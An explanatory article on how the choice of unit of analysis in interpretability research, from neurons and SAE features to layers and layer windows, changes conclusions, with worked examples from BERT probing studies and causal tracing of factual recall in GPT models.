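# How the choice of unit of analysis shapes conclusions in interpretability research

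## What a unit of analysis is, and which ones researchers use

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why a neural network produces the output it does. Most of the networks studied are language models, which generate text. Anyone who has a model's files can read every number it computes, but there are far too many numbers, and they have no labels. Researchers therefore divide the network, or the text it produces, into pieces that they can measure, label or alter. A unit of analysis is whatever a study treats as one such piece, and it can be as small as a single number or as large as a whole conversation. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) argues that an analysis will fail if it makes wrong assumptions about a network's basic units. For instance, examining neurons one at a time will reveal little if the network stores its information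 in combinations of them.

### From tokens to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it has one job: given the tokens so far, assign a probability to every token that could come next. Take the prompt "The keys to the cabinet". The model looks up a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, for each token. These vectors are the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. The residual stream then passes through a series of processing stages, the layers, and each layer adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

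$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. Each part of the model adds its output to the stream, so the last vector equals the starting vector plus the sum of those outputs. Researchers can therefore ask how much any one part contributed.

The attention step, $\mathrm{Attn}$, consists of several attention heads that run in parallel and move information between token positions. At each position, a head computes a "query" vector and compares it with a "key" vector at every position up to that one. The better the match, the more the head copies from that position. In the example, a head might copy the information that "keys" is plural to the position of "cabinet", where the model has to give "are" a higher probability than "is". The MLP works on each position separately.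 It expands the vector into a list of numbers, often four times as long, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and compresses the result back to the original size. An MLP neuron is one entry of the expanded list after the nonlinear function. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, notes that most work in the field uses "neuron" in this sense, though some authors also call any coordinate of the residual stream a neuron.

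After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, counted between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons, in models of roughly two to four billion parameters.

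### Units that someone has to build

Layers, heads and neurons are parts of the model's architecture, but they don't necessarily correspond to concepts a person would recognise. In 2023, Anthropic described a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. It does this by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons and keeping few concepts active at once.

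A direction is a weighted sum of coordinates, $d = \alpha h_i + \beta h_j + \dots$, and a subspace is a set of directions that researchers treat as one unit. A manifold is a curved line or surface in the same space, along which a quantity such as a date can vary. Researchers have to find the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which are not part of the model. Because there are infinitely many possible directions, they usually do this by training a second, smaller system.

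The best-known such system is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Researchers train it on activation vectors $h$ collected at one place in the model. Its encoder converts $h$ into a list of feature strengths $f$, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one SAE feature, and the matching entry of $f$ is its strength on that token. The list $f$ is usually several times longer than $h$. Training minimises

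$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f\rVert_1\,\big]$$

where the squared distance measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the vector and $\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$, the sparsity penalty, is a constant times the sum of the feature strengths. With more features than coordinates there are endless ways to rebuild a vector, most of them using a great many features at once. The penalty puts a price on every active feature, so training keeps a feature active only where it improves the reconstruction by more than it costs, and ReLU sets the others to exactly zero.

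Penalizing the number of active features would be more direct, but that number stays the same under small changes in strength, so gradient descent can't reduce it. With the sum, however, an SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking $f$ and lengthening the columns of $W_d$, so researchers usually fix the columns at length one. The penalty also lowers the strengths of features that are clearly present. Some later versions therefore drop it and keep only the $k$ largest strengths.

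In Anthropic's 2023 work, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, for things like DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A blinded human evaluator scored the features as much easier to interpret than the neurons. This is good evidence that the features are legible but weaker evidence about the model, because the SAE's training loss doesn't measure how the model later uses the layer's activations. Anthropic chose the number of features, which it described as a "knob" for the resolution of the analysis, and the features themselves vary with this and other training choices.

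*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four meanings of "feature": a single neuron, any direction in activation space, an entry in an SAE's dictionary, or a node in a circuit. The paper traces the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Two studies that both report "the features behind" a behaviour may therefore be about different kinds of object.

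The term "circuit" is similarly ambiguous. A circuit is a subset of connected components said to carry out one task. The standard example comes from a small transformer with two layers and no MLPs. Given the sequence A B C A B, it predicts C. One head records at each position which token came just before. A later head attends to an earlier position whose preceding token was B and copies the token there, C. The nodes in this circuit are heads, but a circuit's nodes can also be MLP blocks, neurons or SAE features, so a report that a task "has a circuit" is incomplete without the type of node.

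### Cutting the text, and adding up the results

Besides choosing how to divide up the network, a study has to choose how to divide up the text and what to average or count its results over. Papers often don't distinguish between these three choices.

The default unit of text is the token, because the model computes one prediction per token. Barez and colleagues point out that most methods for finding circuits explain why a model produced one particular token, and that these methods are still hard to apply to behaviour that unfolds over many tokens. Researchers therefore also use larger units. A reasoning trace is the text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer, and researchers may analyse it whole or sentence by sentence. A rollout is one sampled continuation of a text. An episode is a complete conversation or agent run, from first input to last output.

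Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment that varied the unit of text while keeping the model the same. The researchers trained two SAEs on the middle layer of the open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using the same chats. One SAE received the activations for each token, and the other received their average over a turn, meaning one message from the user or the assistant. In one turn they examined, the assistant wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9. The strongest per-token features for that turn had to do with digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-level feature had to do with incorrect answers in number puzzles.

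A second language model acted as judge. It picked the right turn out of ten 95% of the time from per-token features, which often contain specific words, and 74% of the time from turn-level features. But it preferred the turn-level features as a complete description of the turn 77% of the time. An auditor looking for mistakes would clearly rather have the turn-level list. The per-token SAE may not have missed the error, though. It produces a separate set of active features for every token, and a feature for wrong answers could be further down that much longer list. The two SAEs also have different dictionaries, trained on different vectors, so they differ in more than the length of text they describe.

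Finally, researchers decide whether to average over prompts, which can change a conclusion even when the units stay the same. They can look for the circuit behind a single prompt, or pool the scores over a set of prompts and call the result the circuit for the task. Pooling removes noise, but it also removes real variation, so if a model handles different prompts in different ways, the pooled circuit may describe none of them. Li and Subramani extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task and defined the task's circuit as whatever recurs in at least a fraction $P$ of them. With circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, and one method for finding them, the task circuit covered on average 60.8% of a single prompt's circuit at $P = 85\%$, and 38.5% when a component had to appear for every prompt. A reader could therefore call the same model consistent or inconsistent across prompts, depending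 on the threshold.

### Probes, patching, ablation and faithfulness

Researchers use a few tools with almost every unit. One is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. A sufficiently flexible probe may also compute the property itself. One safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels.

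Activation patching tests for use. It needs two runs that differ in one respect, say "The keys" and "The key", and a measure $M$ of the output, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt, $x$, but replaces the activation of some unit $S$ with its value $\tilde{h}_S$ from the second run, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The effect of $S$ is the resulting drop:

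$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})\big)$$

A large drop means the preference for "are" depended on what $S$ carried. Measuring the drop for every unit in turn is slow, so large studies often use gradients to approximate all the effects at once. These approximations are called attribution scores.

Ablation removes a unit's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average value. The unit may never be zero in normal use, in which case some of the drop in performance comes from giving later layers unusual input. Ablation can also understate a unit's importance. When researchers ablate an attention head, other heads sometimes compensate, so a small drop does not prove that the head contributed nothing.

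If ablating a circuit damages the behaviour, the circuit is necessary for it. Faithfulness is about the converse, whether the circuit is enough. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit $C$ and computes the share of the full model's behaviour that remains:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{M(C) - M(\varnothing)}{M(\text{full}) - M(\varnothing)}$$

$M(\varnothing)$ is the score with every component ablated. Suppose the full model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5, and the circuit alone 3.3. Faithfulness is then (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5), or 0.8. Barez and colleagues warn that ratios of this form can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and become erratic when the two scores in the denominator are close. They also use "faithful" in a stricter sense, for circuits that are both necessary and sufficient, so the word's meaning varies between papers. Since the whole model trivially scores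 1, a faithfulness figure means little without the size of the circuit. Sizes are hard to compare across units, because fifty heads and fifty neurons are very different amounts of the network.

### The unit as a hypothesis

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of unit as central to the field. It sorts studies by the kind of thing each one treats as a cause, whereas earlier surveys sorted them by method. It calls these causes mediators because they lie between input and output, and compares them by how fine-grained they are, whether they belong to the model or have to be learned, and whether they are causal bottlenecks. A full layer is a bottleneck because all the model's information about the prompt has to pass through it. If researchers replace a layer's entire output with its value from another prompt, the model gives its answer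 to the other prompt. The same would happen at any full layer, so the result doesn't show anything specific to the layer they chose.

The journal version (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) adds that a good unit should allow explanations that use little of the network (sparsity), cover a wide range of inputs (generality), explain only the behaviour in question (selectivity) and accurately reflect the original model (faithfulness). No unit does best on all four criteria. The table summarises the paper's comparison.

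| Unit | How many there are | Source | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full layers, or their attention and MLP outputs | Few | The model | Quick to test them all | Mix many concepts; hard to interpret |
| Attention heads | Far fewer than neurons | The model | Track relations between tokens | Almost always have several roles |
| Neurons | Many, but countable | The model | Fine-grained | Often respond to unrelated concepts |
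| Sets of neurons | $2^n - 1$ for $n$ neurons | The model | Can capture a concept spread over several neurons | Too many to search |
| Learned directions and subspaces, including SAE features | Infinitely many candidates | Training | Precise and easier to interpret | Depend on the training run; may not match the model |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that the best unit depends on the purpose. They suggest starting with fine-grained learned directions to explain a behaviour without a prior theory, using subspaces to test a specific theory, and using neurons, heads or even layers only to locate something. They offer these pairings as hypotheses, and they had few direct comparisons to draw on. In one, ablating SAE features removed bias from a model better than ablating neurons did. In another, directions found with labelled examples were more effective than SAE features. Both units in the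 second comparison are directions in activation space, so how a unit is found can matter as much as its type.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, are less willing to let the purpose decide the unit. They object that researchers pick a unit, get a promising result with it, and then assume that the phenomenon itself is organised at that level. They want researchers to treat the unit as an empirical hypothesis, which evidence can count against.

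Their main example comes from neuroscience. In the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in complex tasks, some neurons respond selectively to a single task variable. These neurons are not the only ones that carry the information, because researchers can exclude them and still decode the task variables from the activity of the remaining population. The likely reason is mixed selectivity. In *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014) describe prefrontal neurons whose responses depend on complex, non-linear combinations of task variables. Such a neuron might fire for a certain picture only when that picture comes second in a sequence. Many of these neurons, each with a different mixture, can together carry a variable well even though each one looks like a poor indicator of anything on its own. *New insights on single-neuron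 selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* describes the result as a distributed code without clear-cut cell types.

The example shows that a study of single neurons can miss information. It does not show that the brain reads the information out of the population in this way, and Hu and colleagues stress that decoding a variable does not prove that the brain uses it. They also don't think the larger unit is always better. They cite work on artificial networks that found individual units with a recognisable meaning, where changing the unit changed the network's behaviour. They advise testing the neighbouring levels, so someone who finds a selective neuron should check whether the computation survives in the population without it, and someone who finds a pattern across a population should check whether a few neurons would be enough.

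For any interpretability result, we can ask whether the conclusion holds when the unit changes, and whether anything else changed with it. If the conclusion fails under the new unit, the old unit may have produced apparent structure that is not in the model, or the new one may obscure structure that is. But a different model, task or measure could produce the same disagreement.

In a fairly clean test, Li and Subramani built circuits for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five models. They built each circuit from the top 10% of units by attribution score, once using heads and MLP blocks and once using MLP neurons. Units that recurred in at least half the prompts made up a median of 88.6% of a prompt's circuit with heads and blocks, but only 3.9% with neurons. They also tested whether each circuit was specific to its task. With heads and blocks, ablating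 a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks, whereas with neurons the difference was far larger. Heads and blocks therefore support the claim that a task has a stable circuit but not that the circuit is distinctive, while neurons support only the second claim.

The change of unit is the obvious explanation for the contrast, since the models, tasks and prompts stayed the same, but the neuron circuits also leave out attention heads, so they divide only part of the network more finely. This can hardly matter in the two Gemma models, where MLP blocks made up more than nine tenths of the coarse circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, one of the two Llama models in the study, heads made up more than half, and leaving them out could account for some of the contrast. The figures above also all come from one attribution method. With a second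 method, the contrast between the units remained, but the circuits themselves changed. At the level of heads and blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Anyone who compares a head circuit from one paper with a neuron circuit from another therefore has to check the method before attributing a difference to the unit.

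## Layers: does a language model process grammar before meaning?

Layers are the coarsest unit in common use. Because they run in a fixed order, researchers have often interpreted them as a sequence of steps. The best-known such claim concerns BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT was trained mainly to fill in hidden words in a passage, not to generate text. It processes the whole passage at once, so each token's vector can draw on the words to its left and right. The base version has 12 layers and the large version has 24.

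Before models like BERT, engineers often built language software as a pipeline of separate programs. One program labelled each word's part of speech, and the next worked out the sentence's grammatical structure. Later programs found names, then semantic roles (who did what to whom), then coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, reported that these tasks appear in BERT's layers in the same order.

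### Two ways to assign a task to a layer

Tenney and colleagues left BERT unchanged and trained probes on its activations for eight tasks. Each probe takes the vectors for one or two stretches of text, called spans, and predicts a label. In "Pierre Vinken, 61 years old, will join the board", the span "Pierre Vinken" should get the label "person". When that span is paired with the verb, the label should identify Pierre Vinken as the one who joins.

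To find out where the information for a task sits, they gave the probe a weighted mixture of all the layers and let training choose the weights. If $H_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, with layer 0 being the vector that enters the network, the mixture and its centre of gravity are

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)} H_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad E_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \, s^{(\ell)}$$

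The weights $s^{(\ell)}$ are positive and add up to 1, and $\gamma$ is an overall scale. The centre of gravity is therefore an average layer number, weighted by how much the probe relies on each layer.

Their other summary number, the expected layer, comes from a series of probes. One probe sees only layer 0, the next sees layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the top. The gain from layer $\ell$ is the improvement in score when the probe can also use that layer, and the expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

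$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \text{Score}\big(P^{(\ell)}\big) - \text{Score}\big(P^{(\ell-1)}\big), \qquad E_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

Suppose a probe scores 60 with layer 0 alone, 80 with layers 0 to 1, 85 with layers 0 to 2 and 90 with layers 0 to 3. The gains are 20, 5 and 5, so the expected layer is (1 × 20 + 2 × 5 + 3 × 5) / 30, or 1.5.

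Tenney and colleagues reported the order as part-of-speech tagging, parsing, named entities, semantic roles and coreference. But in the 24-layer BERT, the gains in score come mainly in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights are concentrated in layers 9 to 20. A probe can apparently get most examples right early on, although the information is most usable much later, so "the layer where BERT does parsing" could refer to either stage.

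The expected layer also supports the textbook order better than the centre of gravity does. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, correlated each measure with the tasks' positions in the pipeline. The correlation was 0.933 for the expected layer and 0.319 for the centre of gravity. With only eight tasks, the weaker correlation could easily be chance (p = 0.44).

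Tenney and colleagues also pointed out that the order does not hold for every sentence. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", "toronto" is a sports team. The probes identified its semantic role, the thing smoked, by layer 2 or 3, but their label for its entity type changed from place to organisation only in layers 3 to 7. In another sentence, about the organisation "china today", the part-of-speech label changed in layers 3 to 5 and a semantic role emerged in layers 6 to 9, consistent with the pipeline. The claim about BERT therefore describes averages over many examples.

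### How averaging can reverse the order

A task's expected layer depends on the examples used to measure it. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend, 2021) examines how much text a probe needs for each decision, defining context length as the distance from the start of the earliest span to the end of the latest. A probe may need two or three tokens to label a name, whereas a pronoun can be far from the noun it refers to. If BERT needs more layers to connect distant words, a task with many long-distance examples will have a late expected layer, whether or not the task involves meaning.

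In a made-up example, two tasks each have some short and some long examples:

| | Layer for short spans | Layer for long spans | Share of short spans | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 4 | 10 | 90% | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6 |
| Task B | 3 | 9 | 10% | 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4 |

Task B is one layer earlier than task A on both short and long spans, yet on average it looks almost four layers later. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. If both tasks had equal numbers of short and long examples, the average would be layer 7 for A and layer 6 for B, which matches the order within each group.

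Slobodkin and colleagues showed that context length can change the order in which tasks appear across the layers of 12-layer BERT. For each of seven tasks, they trained a probe on all the training examples, then sorted the test examples by context length. The expected layer for coreference, semantic roles, grammatical dependencies and relations between entities rose as they included longer examples. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities within every length range, but dependencies of nine or more tokens had a higher expected layer than named entities of three to five tokens. They found a similar reversal between semantic roles and phrase labels.

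They chose those mixtures to be extreme. As a more realistic test, they took the real distribution of lengths from one task and imposed it on another. In one pair of tasks, the gap between their expected layers became more than 50 times larger, a change of 1.24 layers. In another pair it shrank by 86%, and in some pairs the order reversed. A gap of about one layer between two tasks is therefore weak evidence that BERT processes one before the other.

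Varying the lengths for each task separately could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks. That is a lot for an order that people had described as a natural progression, but it is a small share of the 5,040 possible orders, so distance doesn't make the ranking arbitrary. It is also debatable whether we should always remove the effect of distance. If we want to know how many layers BERT needs to resolve pronouns in ordinary text, we should keep the long distances, because they are part of that task. But they are a problem for the claim that BERT processes grammar before meaning, because that claim attributes the order to the kind of task.

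The layer was the unit of analysis throughout, and Slobodkin and colleagues reproduced the original findings before disputing the interpretation. The mix of examples caused the reversal, so a smaller unit alone would not have prevented it.

### What a single layer number leaves out

A task can also have a late average because its gains are spread over many layers. If a task gains equally from all 24 layers, its expected layer is 12.5, the middle of the network. If another task gains mostly from the first few layers, its expected layer is low. This difference would show that the first task is more spread out, but not that BERT starts it later.

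Niu and colleagues argue that this applies to Tenney's results. The gains for the three most semantic tasks were spread so evenly across layers that they had no clear location. The largest gain came within the first four layers for all eight tasks, and from the first layer for six. A task's place in the pipeline correlated almost as strongly with how unevenly its gains were spread (−0.869) as with its expected layer. The data therefore fit another explanation about equally well, that BERT handles grammar and meaning in parallel throughout its layers and the semantic information is more dispersed. Niu and colleagues also object to averaging layer numbers at all, because the numbers only give an order. This objection seems less serious, since layers are successive steps of the same design, though some may do much more processing than others.

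To see what else varied, Niu and colleagues built a probe called GridLoc. For each layer, it weights every token in the sentence and combines the tokens into one vector. It then weights the layers, and these weights can differ between sentences, whereas Tenney's probes used one set of layer weights for the whole task. Niu and colleagues ran GridLoc on the 12-layer BERT for ten tasks, with 20 random seeds and 30 rounds of training each.

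The tasks tested surface properties such as sentence length, syntactic properties such as whether two neighbouring words had swapped places, and semantic properties such as tense. The surface tasks did rely on lower layers. Across all ten tasks, the rank correlation between the top layer and the textbook order was 0.503, where 1 is perfect agreement. Without the surface tasks it fell to 0.134, so layers hardly separated syntax from semantics. Niu and colleagues also agree with a reviewer that tense and grammatical number, which were classed as semantic, arguably belong to syntax.

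The layer weights were also unstable. For six of the ten tasks, the most heavily weighted layer varied between sentences with a standard deviation of more than one layer. In the swapped-words task, the standard deviation was 2.16 with one random seed and 0.78 with another. The weights on token positions were much steadier. GridLoc put most weight on the verb or its ending for tense, and on the object noun for the number of the object. In nearly every sentence, the same token received the most weight in every layer.

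This is a stronger regularity than depth, but it is also less surprising. English marks tense on the verb, and the residual stream at each position starts from that position's own token, so a probe for tense would naturally rely on the verb. The one exception was more informative. It was a task in which the probe had to tell how many levels a sentence's parse tree has, and GridLoc relied on different kinds of words at different depths, with prepositions at layer 3.19 on average and nouns at 7.33. Parts of speech all belong to the same stage of the pipeline, so a pipeline doesn't explain why prepositions and nouns would be four layers apart.

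De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, had already found something similar within part-of-speech tagging. They probed a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, and at the level of whole tasks the order was roughly the same as in English. The order for part-of-speech tagging and parsing was also consistent across two Dutch datasets from different genres, which supports the finding. But the overall tagging score hid several patterns. On 85% of the test words, the probes for every layer of both models gave the correct tag, so they concentrated on the other 1,720. Accuracy for small, fixed classes such as pronouns rose over about six layers and then levelled off. Nouns reached their best accuracy early, verbs kept improving for longer, and adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in later layers. The Dutch adjective "Duitstalig" (German-speaking)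 got the right tag in the lowest and highest layers, but in five of the layers in between, the probe mistook it for a proper noun.

The choice of probe also affects the order. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) compared several methods by centre of gravity. One conventional probe gave nearly the textbook order, from parts of speech up to coreference. Another placed phrases, semantic roles and coreference below parts of speech, and a prompt-based method put semantic roles first and parts of speech last.

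Simple properties of words are easy to read from BERT's early layers, and tasks that need more context tend to benefit from more layers. The same broad order appeared in Dutch. The evidence does not show that BERT finishes processing grammar before it starts processing meaning, or that the kind of task, rather than the distance between words, explains the order.

### Stages in newer models

Later researchers have mostly described depth by what the layers compute rather than by linguistic categories. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped two adjacent layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. Removing the first layer severely damaged performance, but otherwise the models generally kept 72 to 95% of their prediction accuracy. In the middle layers, swapping did less harm than deleting. These results are hard to reconcile with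 a strict pipeline, in which every step needs the output of the one before.

Broad stages are still possible, and Lad and colleagues proposed four. Early layers join tokens into words and names, a step they call detokenization. The next layers build features of the text, and from about halfway the model turns these into candidates for the next token. The last layers adjust the probabilities. As evidence, they showed that early attention heads focus more on the preceding five tokens, and that neurons which promote particular next tokens become common only after the midpoint. They also warned that the boundaries are fuzzy, and that averaging over many tokens may hide what happens to particular classes of token. Their data were a million tokens of mixed text, so the problem Slobodkin and colleagues found could arise here too.

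*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) avoids averaging over examples by examining the first stage through a model's weights alone, without running the model on text. No mix of sentences can distort the results, but the analysis covers only some aspects of how early layers combine pieces such as "Libert" and "arian", and it doesn't bear on grammar or meaning.

*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) adapts the four stages to models that make predictions from tables of data. The comparison is partly an analogy, but if it holds, the stages probably have more to do with how a deep network makes predictions than with language.

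Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, separated tokens by class. They studied four models, including Llama 3 8B, with TunedLens, which converts the residual stream after any layer into a prediction of the next token. For each word that a model finally predicted, they recorded the first layer at which it was the top candidate. In both Llama 3 8B and Pythia 6.9B, which have 32 layers each, determiners such as "the" first became the top candidate at about layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so at about layer 20.

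Word frequency could produce this result even if the model doesn't process grammar before meaning. In Pythia, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top candidates after the first layer, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replaced roughly 80% of those early candidates. If a model guesses "the" by default, that prediction will appear to have settled early whenever "the" is also the final prediction. Gupta and colleagues offer much the same explanation. They checked that TunedLens wasn't creating the preference for common tokens, but they did not compare function words with equally common content words. They also measured when a model settles on its next word, not when it works out the grammar of the words it has read.

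For factual questions, Gupta and colleagues reported each token position in the answer separately. When the answer was three tokens long, such as "New York City", the first token became the top-ranked prediction at about layer 27 in Pythia, the second at 20 and the third at 12. An average depth for "recalling a fact" would depend on how long the answers in the dataset were and which tokens the researchers counted.

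They also have evidence from activation patching that models do some tasks in two steps. They took the activation from a question about whether a text is positive or negative and inserted it, at the same layer, into a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they patched an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a later one. The models evidently narrow the output to the permitted answers before choosing among them, though neither step corresponds to grammar or meaning.

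Researchers still make the linguistic version of the claim. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) presents it as an established finding, and adds that errors of grammar typically register in earlier layers than errors of meaning. Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) make the most direct recent attempt to support the claim, in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*. Penn also co-wrote the GridLoc critique, and the new method uses no probe.

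Liu and colleagues compare the direction of one token's vector with those of all the others in a passage. They call the token a magnet if this similarity predicts how long the other vectors are. Vectors that point the same way as a "repelling" magnet are short, and those that point the same way as an "attracting" magnet are long. In 100 paragraphs and five models, including BERT, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 1B, the repelling magnets in early layers were mostly function words such as "the" and "was". The correlation between word type and magnet strength reached 0.8 and declined in deeper layers.

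They also tested whether magnets matter, in BERT only, by setting the vectors of strong magnets to zero. Removing the repelling magnets in layer 1 this way cut part-of-speech accuracy from 91.5% to 6.8%, while removing the same number of random tokens cut it to 74.0%. Sentiment accuracy (judging whether a text is positive or negative) fell from 94.9% to 61.1%, compared with 77.9% for random tokens. In layer 12, removing the attracting magnets reduced sentiment accuracy to 69.6%, compared with 90.4% for random tokens, but barely affected part-of-speech tagging.

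The random control makes general damage an unlikely explanation for the effect, but the early and late tests differ in more than layer. The early test removes repelling tokens, mostly function words, while the late test removes attracting tokens. The tasks also differ in more than grammar and meaning, because a part-of-speech tag describes one word and a sentiment label describes a whole text. This is similar to the difference in context distance that Slobodkin and colleagues showed could reverse which task appears to be processed first. Liu and colleagues avoid the averaging in the expected-layer measure, but they don't compare tasks over matched distances. A better test would remove the same words at both depths and use grammatical and semantic tasks that need equally distant context.

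## Windows of layers: where is a fact stored?

When no single layer seems to do much, researchers can treat several neighbouring layers as one unit. The best-known result of this kind concerns where language models store facts. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", a language model continues with "Seattle", so its weights must contain that fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) argued in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* that GPT models recall facts in the MLPs of their middle layers, while processing the last token of the subject's name. Their main evidence was that restoring MLP layers had the largest effect in the middle of the model. They restored ten MLP layers at a time, because restoring single ones had almost no effect.

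### Causal tracing step by step

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching with three runs. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt and the researchers save all its activations. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens as these enter the network, so the model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about. The third run has the same noise, but the researchers restore the clean activation at one chosen place and let the rest of the computation proceed. If $P(o)$ is the probability of the right answer, the total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of the restored activation are

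$$\text{TE} = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o), \qquad \text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run, so a restoration could recover about 18.6 percentage points. The table shows how much of that they recovered at the last token of the subject.

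| What they restored | Layers restored together | Largest average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 1 | 8.7 points, at layer 15 |
| MLP output | 1 | "generally negligible" |
| MLP outputs | 10 | 6.6 points, centred on layer 17 |
| Attention outputs | 10 | 1.6 points |

The first two rows are consistent. The residual stream at layer 15 includes everything the earlier layers have added, so the 8.7 points don't come from layer 15 alone. Meng and colleagues concluded that the information builds up over many layers, so they restored MLP outputs in ten consecutive layers at a time.

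Meng and colleagues also had evidence that the MLPs matter that did not depend on a window of ten layers. They restored the residual stream at one layer while holding the MLPs at that token to their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then had no effect, but restoring higher layers still worked. The MLPs in between must therefore matter, but this test also treats them as a group. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

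### What the window adds

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured how much of the peak comes from restoring layers jointly. They restored the MLPs of GPT-2 XL one at a time, which produced a weak peak. They then added up the effects of neighbouring layers and compared the sum with the effect of restoring the same layers together. The joint peak was 1.40 times as high as the summed peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten.

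A sliding window smooths the curve even if the layers don't interact. If only one layer had an effect, it would raise the result for every window that included it, so a spike one layer wide would become a plateau ten layers wide. Adding up single-layer effects smooths the curve in the same way, so smoothing can't explain why the joint peak is higher.

Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons for the difference. When researchers restore only one MLP, the next MLPs still receive a partly corrupted vector and add wrong information to it, whereas restoring a window also overwrites their outputs. The layers may also have a joint effect that none of them has alone. Suppose that the corrupted model gives the right answer odds of 1 to 15, about 6%, and that each of four restored layers doubles the odds. Restoring one layer raises the probability to 12%, a gain of less than 6 points. Restoring all four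 raises it to 52%, a gain of 45 points, about twice the sum of the separate gains.

In this example the excess comes entirely from measuring probabilities. That can't be the whole explanation for GPT-2 XL, because Zhang and Nanda typically found an excess of at least 20% across their measures, which included logit differences. So a layer with a small effect on its own may still contribute, and a window may have a large effect even if no single layer in it holds the fact.

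Window size can also change where a peak appears. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced facts in the 28-layer model GPT-J. With a window of ten, the value plotted at layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, but the value at layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, because there are no earlier layers to restore. This gives layer 5 an advantage over layers 1 to 4. With smaller windows, many of the peaks at layer 5 moved closer to layer 1.

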